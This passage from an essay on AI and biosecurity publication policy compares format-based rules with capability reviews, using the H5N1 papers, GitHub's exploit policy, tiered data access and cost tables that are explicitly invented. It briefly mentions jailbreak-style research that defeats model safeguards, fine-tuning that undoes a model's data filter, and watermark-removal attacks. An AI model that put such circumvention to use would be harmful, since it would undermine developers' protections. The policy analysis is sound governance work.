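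A similar dispute concerns what is already public. An artifact that mostly repeats existing work gives little uplift, but Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature. Taken literally, that would rule out much of question 3. But small increases can compound, which is a good reason for the exclusion and one that Tse and colleagues also recognise. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful attacks by 10%, every developer could call its own contribution minor while the total grew to about 2.6 times its original level.

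One remedy is to calculate the risk twice, against what is public now and against a fixed starting point. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fixed baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and measures the added risk when all of them use it fully. This baseline is suitable for estimating AI's total effect, but it would overstate the effect of one more model or program, because attackers already have the earlier ones.

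Looking ahead can also make an artifact seem more dangerous. In the worked example, cheaper conversion raised the number of successes from the recipe without any change to its text. Tse and colleagues therefore say that a comparison at the time of release is not enough to determine how much harm may follow, and they ask developers to retest after material changes to a model, its tools or its training. Developers can't retract an earlier release in response to new tests, so it makes more sense to estimate *p*₁ with the tools attackers will probably have in a few years, even though this makes part of the assessment a forecast.

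### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

A dispute over bird flu research shows how reliable risk judgments are when experts have time and good information. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a substitute for humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication.

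In December 2011, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, the board recommended withholding key details. It wanted the journals to report the general finding without helping anyone recreate the viruses. The finding mattered because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals.

The board reversed its advice at a meeting on March 29 and 30, 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Both papers appeared later that year.

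Much of the evidence had changed in the meantime. The researchers had presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and clarified their manuscripts. The board also considered unpublished information about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing.

The majority concluded that neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They thought knowing the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses, and worried that redaction would damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance needs. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka attributes the change to a better understanding of what the work meant for public health.

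The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" because the altered viruses seemed as harmful as the original strain. They doubted that surveillance systems could use the mutation data soon, and feared that the data would distract from more important mutations in nature. The two sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what it added and what defenders would gain from it.

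The reversal suggests that the first recommendation depended partly on points the authors could have clarified. It doesn't show that the board's judgment was poor, because the board had better information the second time. The split vote on Fouchier's paper is more troubling. Even after two days that included discussions with the authors and security experts, two members chosen at random would have agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The board was unanimous on Kawaoka's paper, so the disagreement was limited to the closer case.

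NSABB also had no good intermediate option. Redaction works best if someone can pass the missing details to the public-health scientists who need them, and the board reported a "critical need" for a secure way to do this. It added that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, but both groups had already made the viruses by the time the board saw these papers.

### Scores and agreement between reviewers

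Atanda and colleagues designed a more regular procedure for RAND's own biosecurity centre. Researchers complete two forms with 26 questions between them, first in the early stages of a project and again before publication. They score likelihood from 1 to 5, on a scale adapted from US intelligence agencies, and consequences from 1 to 5 as well. The averages, after an adjustment, lead to a cell in a five-by-five grid, which suggests one of four outcomes:

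- proceed without restrictions
- publish the results without hazardous details, such as the methodology or sensitive datasets
- share the results only with people who need to know them
- do not conduct the research

The second outcome is almost the opposite of a ban on executable files, because the first thing it removes is the written method.

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid's lowest likelihood score can cover both a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance, although the expected harm differs by a factor of 100. This matters most for unlikely catastrophes, which are much of what biosecurity specialists worry about. The working paper recommends taking particular care with these cases and possibly calculating the expected harm directly.

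Two reviewers using the same form may still give different scores, and direct studies of agreement about misuse risk are hard to find. Navaie reports good agreement on a scoring guide for research on AI alignment, with a kappa of 0.79 across eight papers. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) But that guide assesses how well researchers document and check their claims, which reviewers can mostly find in the paper, whereas assessing misuse risk requires them to estimate how many people will misuse a result.

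Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's model and gave broadly similar median estimates. Their ranges were also very wide, and seeing the model's figures may have influenced their own. Righetti notes that experts with similar models have elsewhere reached vastly different conclusions, as Fouchier and Klotz did about laboratory accidents.

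A rough ranking is enough for some purposes. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, created the Global Risk Index to identify which biological AI tools most need attention. Zakaria explains that the team found 1,131 tools, selected 57 and scored them on misuse-relevant capabilities and on maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up).

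These ratings cover what a tool can do and how easily someone could obtain and use it. They do not estimate the number of hostile actors or subtract the benefit to defenders. A Red rating is therefore a reason to examine a tool more closely, which is how Zakaria presents the index. The index is not a list of tools to ban.

### When the assessment is itself hazardous

To explain why an artifact is dangerous, an assessor has to say which part matters, who could use it and what they would still need. A thorough answer to the eight questions could therefore guide an attacker. Even a ranking without explanations may create an attention hazard by pointing attackers to the highest-ranked artifacts.

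The Global Risk Index seems to have been written with this in mind. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it assessed. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the tools in the highest category are open source, so withholding their names doesn't stop people from downloading them, but it makes the most worrying ones harder to pick out among more than a thousand others.

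As with closed tests, outsiders can't check the ratings or correct mistakes in them. The H5N1 decision has the same problem, because nobody outside the board can tell how much the classified briefing contributed or whether it justified the majority's confidence.

To make reviews more transparent, Atanda and colleagues suggest releasing anonymised case summaries or statistics about past decisions. They also warn against relying too much on restricted circulation. One of their advisers said that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

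RAND is developing a successor to the index that will monitor new tools continuously. A public website will carry summaries, and trusted government audiences will have access to the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that would give developers a risk estimate and suggested safeguards based on a tool's features and how they intend to release it. This would help developers without requiring a public list of dangerous tools. But someone could also enter the features of other people's tools and use the scores to find the most dangerous ones, much as the drug researchers did with their toxicity predictor, so the calculator's own risks may need to be assessed too.

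## The arguments for and against format rules

Checking whether a file is executable takes seconds, and hardly anyone would dispute the result, but a rule based on that check may block the wrong artifacts. Assessing each artifact's risk instead requires experts' time and can still end in a split vote. Legal scholars have studied this trade-off for decades in areas unrelated to research.

### Rules and standards

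In law, a rule settles in advance what people may do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that to be decided case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards.

The better choice therefore depends on how many cases there will be. Suppose a good list of restricted file types takes 2,000 hours to draw up and 0.01 hours (36 seconds) to apply to each artifact. A standard such as "no serious uplift" takes 200 hours to write and 5 hours to apply. The list is cheaper overall once the number of artifacts, *n*, satisfies

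*n* > (2,000 − 200) / (5 − 0.01) ≈ 361.

A large conference would pass that number in its first year. A laboratory that publishes 50 artifacts a year would need more than seven years, and by then the list might be obsolete.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. With a standard, they may not find out until after they have acted. That is tolerable on the roads, where a court can decide after a crash what speed was reasonable and make the driver pay. But a ruling that a paper should have stayed private is of little use once the paper is public, so someone has to apply a capability standard to every item before release, including thousands that would never have caused a dispute.

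In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of 16 is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. A ban on executable files would similarly stop a harmless calendar program and allow written instructions for building a dangerous one. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the same theory, explains that Schauer doesn't consider such rules defective, although each bad result raises the question of whether to revise them.

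The alternative is to treat the rule as a rule of thumb and depart from it when it gives the wrong result. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while turning away a bear extends it, which seems to claim more authority. An editor enforcing a ban on executable files would likewise want to waive it for harmless programs and extend it to dangerous appendices. But doing so consistently would mean judging the danger of every submission, which is a capability review. So a format rule saves time only if the editor accepts some wrong results.

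Format and capability don't correspond exactly to rules and standards. The federal condition that a gun file be "ready for insertion" into a machine concerns format, but officials have to judge readiness case by case. A rule can also concern capability. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, gives the example of requiring developers to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An inspector can easily check whether the evaluation took place, but it is harder to check whether the result was acceptable.

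### The case for format rules

Kaplow and Schauer weren't writing about research, and it is hard to find anyone who defends a pure format rule for AI publications. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a camp that wants more restraint in disclosing code and results, but only where publication would help bad actors, which is a condition about capability. The case for a format rule has to be assembled from arguments that people make separately:

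1. Authors know in advance what the rule forbids.
2. Software can do the checking.
3. Reviewers have little room for favouritism or censorship.
4. Ideas remain free.
5. Ready-to-run files mostly help the least skilled attackers, who are also the most numerous.
6. Nobody has to test a dangerous capability.

Developers need to know whether a regulation covers them before they have to comply, as *From Principles to Rules* points out, and a model's capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. By contrast, a research group knows on the first day of a project whether it will produce code. Some formats are harder to classify. Many AI researchers work in notebooks, files that combine prose, results and runnable code, and two editors could disagree about whether a notebook is a document. But once somebody has decided, the answer applies to every notebook, whereas a decision that one notebook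 is dangerous gives little guidance about the next. This predictability seems to be a real advantage, though Schauer thinks people often overstate its value in law. It would be easy to measure by asking several editors to sort the same files.

Software can check a file's contents as well as its name, so renaming a program wouldn't hide it. Software would be less reliable at catching a link to the author's own website, and it wouldn't flag a plain-English instruction file for an AI agent. Supporters can reply that most authors aren't trying to evade the rule. Keeping out honest authors' programs still matters, because the danger comes from readers, and those programs are as useful to them as anyone else's. However, the cost advantage of format rules may shrink if AI models learn to judge the danger of submissions reliably.

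Schauer puts more weight on power than on predictability. A police officer told to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles per hour can't decide who deserves a ticket, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" can. *From Principles to Rules* likewise says that regulators typically have limited discretion under specific rules and significant discretion under broad principles. An editor with a list of file types would find it harder to reject a rival's paper by calling it dangerous.

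Critics can answer that the power has only moved to whoever writes the list. A ban on releasing weights would burden developers who publish their models but not companies that sell access to theirs, and those companies would probably want a say in the drafting. But a list is public, so people can object to it before it affects them. As far as the published arguments show, no one has tested whether lists lead to fairer decisions about research.

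The claim about ideas resembles a compromise described before GPT-2 in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), in which researchers withhold some details and publish the rest. A format rule would specify in advance which details to withhold. In the article, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said that selective openness would definitely set research back but was a worthwhile trade-off.

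One objection to rules that withhold code but allow text is that if the text explains an idea well enough for other scientists to use it, attackers can use it too, and if it doesn't, science has lost something. Supporters can reply that readers differ in skill. A trained scientist may be able to rebuild a program from a text that is useless to an unskilled attacker, who could only have downloaded the program.

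The case for format rules therefore depends heavily on the claim about unskilled attackers. The first half of that claim has some support, since OpenAI found people with little technical skill discussing misuse of GPT-2, and Shevlane and Dafoe argue that code adds most for less capable actors. The second half is mainly an inference from unskilled people outnumbering skilled ones. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people in either group want to do harm. The number of attackers also matters less than the damage they do. If withholding a program stops 900 people who would each have caused $1,000 of damage, but not ten experts who each cause $1 million, it prevents about 8% of the total damage. The experts could also rebuild the program and pass it on to the 900.

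The least familiar advantage of format rules is that officials can apply them without running dangerous tests. To find out whether an artifact enables something terrible, someone may have to make it do so, as when the drug researchers reversed their toxicity scores and generated thousands of candidate poisons. But someone still has to find out which formats deserve restriction. The argument makes the most sense as a case for having a few specialists test a sample of artifacts under secure conditions, so that thousands of editors don't have to. Some testing is still necessary, because without it nobody would know whether the rule worked.

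### The case against them

The most obvious objection to format rules is that the same content can be published in another form. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper about changing what a language model knows, shows how easily this happens without anyone intending to evade a rule. Its checklist includes the same safeguards question that NeurIPS uses, and the paper answers "Yes" because it releases no edited model, only research code, configurations and instructions for reproducing the results. It says that these limits reduce the risk that the release "directly enables deployment of altered models".

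The method may be harmless, and the instructions are for tests on public benchmarks. But the word "directly" matters because a reader with the code and access to the same original models could presumably make the edited versions. This precaution withholds the weights and publishes the code, which is the reverse of a ban on executable files. Two institutions could each call their format rule a safeguard while requiring authors to withhold what the other allows.

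Supporters fairly reply that converting between formats takes effort, and that a rule can be worthwhile even if some readers make that effort. This argument weakens as conversion gets easier, which is happening quickly in software. Withholding code can even help attackers if defenders are slower to rebuild it, as the hypothetical figures for the repair agent showed.

Authors may also respond to a format rule by describing their methods in more detail. If a conference forbids code but still expects reproducible results, a conscientious author would write a longer appendix that lists every setting and explains each step. An AI agent could follow that appendix more easily than the untidy program it replaced, so the rule would have increased the supply of usable instructions. This is speculation, but a conference that adopted such a rule could test it by comparing methods sections from before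 and after.

Most of the code that the rule blocks would be harmless. Without it, other researchers could not check results as easily, and defenders would lose tools such as the software-repair agent. Supporters might reply that anyone who needs a blocked program can rebuild it from the paper, but this argument is limited because attackers can rebuild it too. The rule is worthwhile only where rebuilding is easy for legitimate users and hard for attackers. That may be true in some fields, but it has to be shown for each one.

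Finally, a list of formats goes out of date. *From Principles to Rules* says that specific rules for new technologies need updating more often than broad principles do, and that updating them can be difficult. A list written in 2019 might have named weights and source code but not the instruction files that people now give to agents. Capability standards partly share this problem. Their wording may last, but decisions made under them go out of date because a model that gave considerable uplift in 2019 gives none today.

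### What GitHub did with an exploit

GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has had to choose between these approaches. In March 2021 it removed a security researcher's working demonstration of how to exploit ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's email server software that attackers were already using (The Hacker News, 2021). Microsoft owns GitHub, so GitHub was deciding whether code that attacked its parent company's product was too dangerous to share.

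Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal kept defenders from studying the exploit and working out how to detect it, while attackers carried on. Tenable sells security products and speaks for one side of the dispute, and the piece doesn't establish how many defenders needed the removed copy.

The following month GitHub proposed a new policy in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). It would ban "actively harmful content" but welcome "at-rest code" (code that sits in a repository without being part of an attack) that supports security research. SecurityWeek reported that security researchers were unhappy with the draft, even though it was partly meant to clarify words such as "exploit" and "malware". GitHub revised it after five weeks of discussion, and in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits,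 malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) it thanked the critics for their suggestions.

Under its current policy, GitHub permits dual-use security content and assumes that people post it with good intentions. It may restrict a copy in rare cases of very widespread abuse, if attackers are using the site itself to deliver an exploit or malware. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in to see the content, not by deleting it.

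GitHub's policy treats an exploit differently once attackers start using it, even though what the exploit can do hasn't changed, so it is neither a format rule nor quite a capability rule. This approach means GitHub doesn't have to predict misuse, and defenders can normally study exploits freely. However, GitHub acts only after the abuse has begun, when copies may exist elsewhere. A similar policy would be much harder to justify for something that could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone used it.

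### Objections to capability rules

Rejecting format rules means relying on capability rules, which are often vague, as the dispute over the 2026 biology policy showed. Legal standards such as "reasonable" are vague too, but courts publish their decisions, so after enough cases people know roughly what the standards mean. A publication board often can't do this, because explaining why it restricted a paper could reveal what was dangerous about it. Its standard may therefore get no clearer as it decides more cases.

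The reviews also place a heavy burden on researchers. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* notes complaints from researchers that US biology policy takes undue time, discourages valuable research and still overlooks work of concern. All three complaints could be true if the policy scrutinised the wrong projects, and so was too strict with some and too lax with others. *From Principles to Rules* partly defends broad principles because they let the people being regulated, who are more likely to have the relevant expertise, work out how to comply. However, broad principles make it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and researchers judging their own work have an interest in what they conclude.

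Experts may also disagree, as members of the biosecurity board did about Fouchier's bird flu paper. Two equally dangerous papers could then receive different decisions because they went to different reviewers. A format rule may be just as unfair to harmless papers, but it applies to all of them in the same way.

The objection about power is now the most prominent one in the debate over open weights. Dries Buytaert, founder of the website-publishing software Drupal, warns in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. He reports that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed an industry letter defending open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied supporting a ban on open models after critics accused the company of it. He called open models without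 dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei's position is a capability rule, and it does avoid one unfairness of a ban on weights, since closed models would face the same tests. It doesn't fully answer Buytaert, because a large company can afford more testing than a small one. Buytaert would allow publication by default and block a release only on clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

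- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other existing tools?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people simply get something similar from another country or website?

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would. A rule this narrow would be cheaper and less vague than a general review for misuse. But it requires clear evidence before a release that nobody can reverse, and that evidence is hard to get if most of it becomes available only afterwards.

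### Effects on safety research

AI safety researchers often have to do what they are trying to prevent. They look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, build agents that attack test networks, and measure how quickly someone could restore an ability that a developer had removed. A strict capability rule could therefore restrict the research that identifies dangers.

The protein-model study, for example, found that fine-tuning undoes a data filter with little compute. The finding is useful to regulators, but an attacker can also learn from it that undoing the filter is likely to work. A reviewer who considered only how much the finding would help attackers might have asked Maiwald and colleagues to remove it. A rule against releasing code and weights would have let them publish the finding but made it harder for others to check.

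Format rules mostly affect the tools of safety research, including evaluation software, while capability rules can also affect its findings. For most safety research, losing a finding seems worse than losing a tool, because other people can write new tools once they know what to look for.

It is uncertain how often this would happen. Complaints from researchers are easy to find but hard to weigh, because abandoned projects leave no papers to count. One could compare how many researchers enter and leave a field before and after a policy change, but changes in funding and in the popularity of topics could also affect those numbers.

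Restricting publication also hurts some fields more than others, because disclosure helps defenders most where they can make repairs quickly, as Shevlane and Dafoe argue. Tenable's complaint about the missing exploit would apply to the repair agent's test scripts, but much less to a method for imitating people's voices.

### A comparison on 10,000 artifacts

Real error rates for these rules are hard to find, so the following comparison uses invented ones. Suppose 10,000 artifacts are awaiting release and 20 are hazardous. An institution can check every file's format or give every artifact a full capability review, at five hours each.

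| | Format rule | Capability review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Hazardous artifacts caught | 8 | 17 |
| Hazardous artifacts missed | 12 | 3 |
| Harmless artifacts wrongly restricted | 600 | 50 |
| Share of restricted artifacts that are hazardous | 1.3% | 25% |

The review is more accurate in every respect, but it would occupy nearly 30 people full-time for a year. To compare the options, the institution needs to put a price on time and mistakes. Say an hour of reviewing costs 100 dollars and wrongly restricting a harmless artifact costs 2,000 dollars in lost use. Let *H* be the average harm, in dollars, from each hazardous artifact that gets through. The total costs are then:

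- no rule: 20*H*
- format rule: 1.21 million + 12*H*
- capability review: 5.1 million + 3*H*

| Average harm per missed artifact (*H*) | No rule | Format rule | Capability review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | **$2.0 million** | $2.4 million | $5.4 million |
| $300,000 | $6.0 million | **$4.8 million** | $6.0 million |
| $1 million | $20.0 million | $13.2 million | **$8.1 million** |

At these prices, having no rule is cheapest if *H* is below about $151,000, the capability review is cheapest if *H* is above about $432,000, and the format rule is cheapest only in between. *H* is an average, so it can be high even if disasters are rare. An artifact with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm counts as $1 million of harm.

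The point at which the review overtakes the format rule moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Changed assumption | Capability review beats the format rule if *H* is above |
|---|---|
| None | $432,000 |
| Readers rebuild 6 of the 8 caught artifacts from published text | $259,000 |
| Authors also spend five hours on each review | $988,000 |
| Reviewers catch only 10 and wrongly restrict 600 | $2.5 million |
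| Only 2 of the 10,000 artifacts are hazardous | $4.3 million |
| A review takes one hour and is equally accurate | Any value |
| Each wrongly restricted artifact costs $10,000 | Any value |

The reviewers' accuracy is probably the least certain of these figures. Reviewers who risk punishment for missing a danger, as institutions do under the 2026 biology policy, might well restrict hundreds of harmless artifacts. They would then block as much useful work as the format rule and spend 500 times as many hours doing it. On the other hand, an AI system that could help them review an artifact properly in an hour would remove most of the case for the format rule, which is that it takes so little time to apply.

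The last row is most relevant to people who worry most about lost research. The format rule saves reviewers work, but it passes much of the cost on to the people who make and use 600 harmless artifacts. If those artifacts are worth more than about 9,100 dollars each, the review is better than the format rule even if the hazardous artifacts do no harm, although in that case having no rule would be better still.

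The figures also count each of the 20 hazardous artifacts equally, though one of them might account for nearly all the danger. A rule that names weights is certain to catch that artifact if it is a file of weights and certain to miss it if it is a paper, while a review that catches 17 out of 20 would miss it about 15% of the time. Even an institution that can't identify the most dangerous artifact in advance may know enough to run a quick format check on everything and reserve the five-hour reviews for some of the artifacts.

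## Rules that combine format and capability

Combined rules usually start with a quick check of all work and send some of it to a capability review, where reviewers decide how much access people should have, from open release to none. Format can be one factor in the quick check, along with the work's subject. Using format this way does less damage than banning a format outright, because a harmless program that gets flagged takes some reviewing time and is delayed, but its authors can still publish it.

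DNA suppliers already work this way. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, they compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and investigate matches above a set threshold. They also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible, since an order that is routine for a vaccine laboratory may be worrying from an unknown customer.

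### Two stages on 10,000 artifacts

The earlier comparison can include this design, again with invented figures. Suppose the quick check takes six minutes per artifact, or 1,000 hours for all 10,000, and sends 500 to reviewers, including 18 of the 20 hazardous ones. At five hours each, the reviews take 2,500 hours. If reviewers catch 17 of every 20 hazardous artifacts, as before, they will catch about 15 of these 18. The institution spends 3,500 hours instead of 50,000 and misses 5 hazardous artifacts instead of 3.

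If reviewers also wrongly restrict 50 harmless artifacts, as in the full review, the total cost at the same prices is $450,000 + 5*H*, where *H* is again the average harm from each hazardous artifact that gets through. Fifty is probably too many, because reviewers now see only 482 harmless artifacts, though these are the most suspicious-looking ones.

| Average harm per missed artifact (*H*) | Cheapest of the three earlier options | Two stages |
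|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | No rule, $2.0 million | **$1.0 million** |
| $300,000 | Format rule, $4.8 million | **$2.0 million** |
| $1 million | Capability review, $8.1 million | **$5.5 million** |
| $5 million | **Capability review, $20.1 million** | $25.5 million |

Two stages are cheapest when *H* is between $30,000 and about $2.3 million. Above that, the two extra misses cost more than the hours saved.

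These results depend heavily on how well the quick check works. If it sent only 10 of the 20 hazardous artifacts to reviewers, they would catch eight or nine, hardly more than the format rule does, and reviewing everything would be cheaper once *H* passed about $547,000. A check of file types alone could easily miss that many, because it would ignore recipes and plain-English instruction files. A rule should therefore use format as a reason to review an artifact, but never as a reason to exempt one. New Jersey's gun-file statute does exempt files by format, because it applies its test of function only to files that first meet its test of form.

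For AI research, the person doing the check might ask three things:

- Does the artifact include weights, a working tool or an automatic scorer?
- Is it about a listed subject, such as virology or attacks on computers?
- Could someone with a current AI agent follow it to a harmful result?

A single yes would trigger a mandatory review. The last question requires a judgment about capability, which can only be rough in six minutes.

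Someone also has to test the check, because it can miss dangers or raise too many false alarms. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found both problems when they gave four DNA-screening tools short fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two tools worked reliably on all but the shortest fragments, one missed many, and another flagged too many harmless sequences. Updated tools from the last two suppliers did better. But the tools look for resemblance to known dangers, a method Wittmann and colleagues expect to become less effective as AI design improves.

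Running the check on material already known to be hazardous, as Wittmann and colleagues did, is a better test than reviewing a random sample of the artifacts it let through. If 2 hazardous artifacts remain among 9,500, a sample of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including either.

### Four working or proposed designs

Three designs that combine format and capability are in use: GitHub's policy on exploit code, the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and a scheme for sharing sensitive protein data, which Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. Navaie has proposed a fourth, a code for AI alignment research.

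| Design | What triggers a review | Who judges | What they withhold | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navaie's code | The authors want to withhold something | The lead researcher, an outside safety reviewer and an outside expert | Whatever adds capability, such as prompts, weights or attack details | Any researcher, to a partly new committee |
| Protein data scheme | A scientist requests access | An expert biosecurity committee | Sensitive data and software, in tiers | Microsoft describes no appeal |
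| GitHub's policy | Abuse of the content | GitHub staff | GitHub's own copy, usually behind a login | Users, to GitHub |
| Coordinated disclosure | Someone finds a flaw | The finder and the software's maintainer | Details of the flaw, until a repair or an agreed date | Usually nobody |

### Navaie's disclosure ladder

Navaie separates the evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. Drug companies, for example, publish trial protocols and data on side effects without publishing how they make the drug. Navaie's disclosure ladder applies this idea to research artifacts at four levels:

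- **L0, public:** the code, the evaluation method, the overall results and whatever data the law allows.
- **L1, public with redactions:** the same, without the prompts, weights or attack details that would add capability.
- **L2, controlled access:** sensitive artifacts go only to vetted people who repeat the experiments or look for weaknesses.
- **L3, delayed release:** the authors announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or someone has found a way to reduce it.

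File type doesn't determine the level. A group at L1 could remove one paragraph of plain text and publish all its code. The levels also don't form a strict sequence, because a group can delay public release and give vetted people access in the meantime. No level covers artifacts that should never be released.

To approve a restriction, the committee must record who could misuse the artifact and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Any missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. People can challenge a restriction for being too broad, for coming from a committee that wasn't independent, or for outlasting its review date. At least half the members of the second committee must be new to the case.

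However, the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so authors who see no danger in their work would publish it. The procedure protects against needless secrecy much better than against careless release, and a venue that adopted it would still need a quick check of the work nobody asks to withhold.

It is also one author's proposal, which Navaie says has not been validated. The scoring guide's agreement figure of 0.79 comes from the only three papers that a second person also scored.

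### Managed access to protein designs

The protein data scheme began with a study by Microsoft researchers and others, published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI to design variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and found that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of variants at more than 75,000.

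The researchers treated this like a newly discovered software flaw. They worked confidentially with suppliers and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and published only after the suppliers had widely adopted a repair. (WBHM notes that the repaired software still missed a small fraction of the variants.)

The researchers then had to decide what to release with the paper. Microsoft says that some of the experts it consulted wanted full transparency and others wanted restraint. The researchers entrusted the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, in tiers from low-risk summaries to critical software. Applicants for access state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and those approved by a committee sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The scheme also includes provisions for declassifying material as risks subside and for transferring responsibility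 to another organisation if IBBIS closes. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard before.

The 2026 follow-up study uses the same arrangement. Wittmann and colleagues published their methods and results, but readers must request the supplementary data from IBBIS. The data record each fragment and whether each tool flagged it, and such detailed feedback would help someone get past the screening. File type is a poor guide to what should be withheld, because a ban on executable code would not have restricted these data.

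Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and few university groups could afford to do the same. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that hosting costs continue long after a project ends and that promotion committees don't reward researchers for managing access. An academic group that wants to be careful may therefore find it easier to publish everything or nothing.

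Other proposals apply the same approach to complete systems. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, would match access to the risk of each tool, partly because developers who know their users can oversee what they do. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, would control individual answers from a hosted model. Software would sort each answer into a risk category, and only users with a verified institution would receive answers on topics such as advanced virology. This could stop someone from splitting a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, because each answer would still require verification. Wybitul presents this as a concept and has not tested it.

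### GitHub's rule about use

GitHub reviews exploit code mainly in response to abuse, as it did with the ProxyLogon exploit, which it removed in 2021. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reports that the company defended the removal by saying its rules did not allow exploits for flaws that attackers were already using. GitHub later adopted a narrower policy, which bans direct support for unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", such as downtime, physical damage or data loss. The definition excludes content that had a dual-use purpose before the abuse.

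Users can appeal, but only to GitHub itself. GitHub says it may reverse a decision to act or not to act, so an appeal could in principle also help someone who thinks GitHub wrongly left an exploit online.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) takes a similar approach to software for making fake images or recordings of people. This is a harder case for a rule about use, because a software update can't undo the damage to the reputation of someone shown in a fake video.

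### Delays and cryptographic commitments

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, gives them time to fix it and then publishes. The delay would achieve much less for a method of making poison, which is just as dangerous after 90 days.

When a group delays publication, outsiders can't tell whether it really has the result it claims. A cryptographic commitment helps. The group runs its report through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the report, but changing even one letter of the report would produce a different string. When the group publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it is the original.

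If the secret is easy to guess, such as the name of a program, a reader could hash every likely answer until one matched, so the group should add a long random string to the secret before hashing it. A commitment also doesn't show that the report is correct. Someone could commit to ten contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be true.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, used both techniques. They tested attacks that remove watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated media. They notified the watermarks' developers, reported how well the attacks worked, and held back the most effective settings for 90 days. They also say they hashed their analysis plan before collecting data, so readers could check that they hadn't changed it to suit the results.

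The value of a delay or a commitment depends on how carefully people handle the files. The section of the paper that is supposed to contain the hash doesn't include one, so readers of the paper can't check the plan. The paper also lists the parameters of its attacks among the contents of its archive, so it is unclear how much was withheld.

AI developers may find the 90-day delay harder to manage than human researchers do. A maintainer can usually fix one flaw in that time, but if a laboratory's agents report 200 in the same week, most may still be unfixed at the deadline. The laboratory would have to stagger its reports or help write the fixes, which is a good reason to give maintainers a tool like the software-repair agent early.

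### Leaks and unequal access

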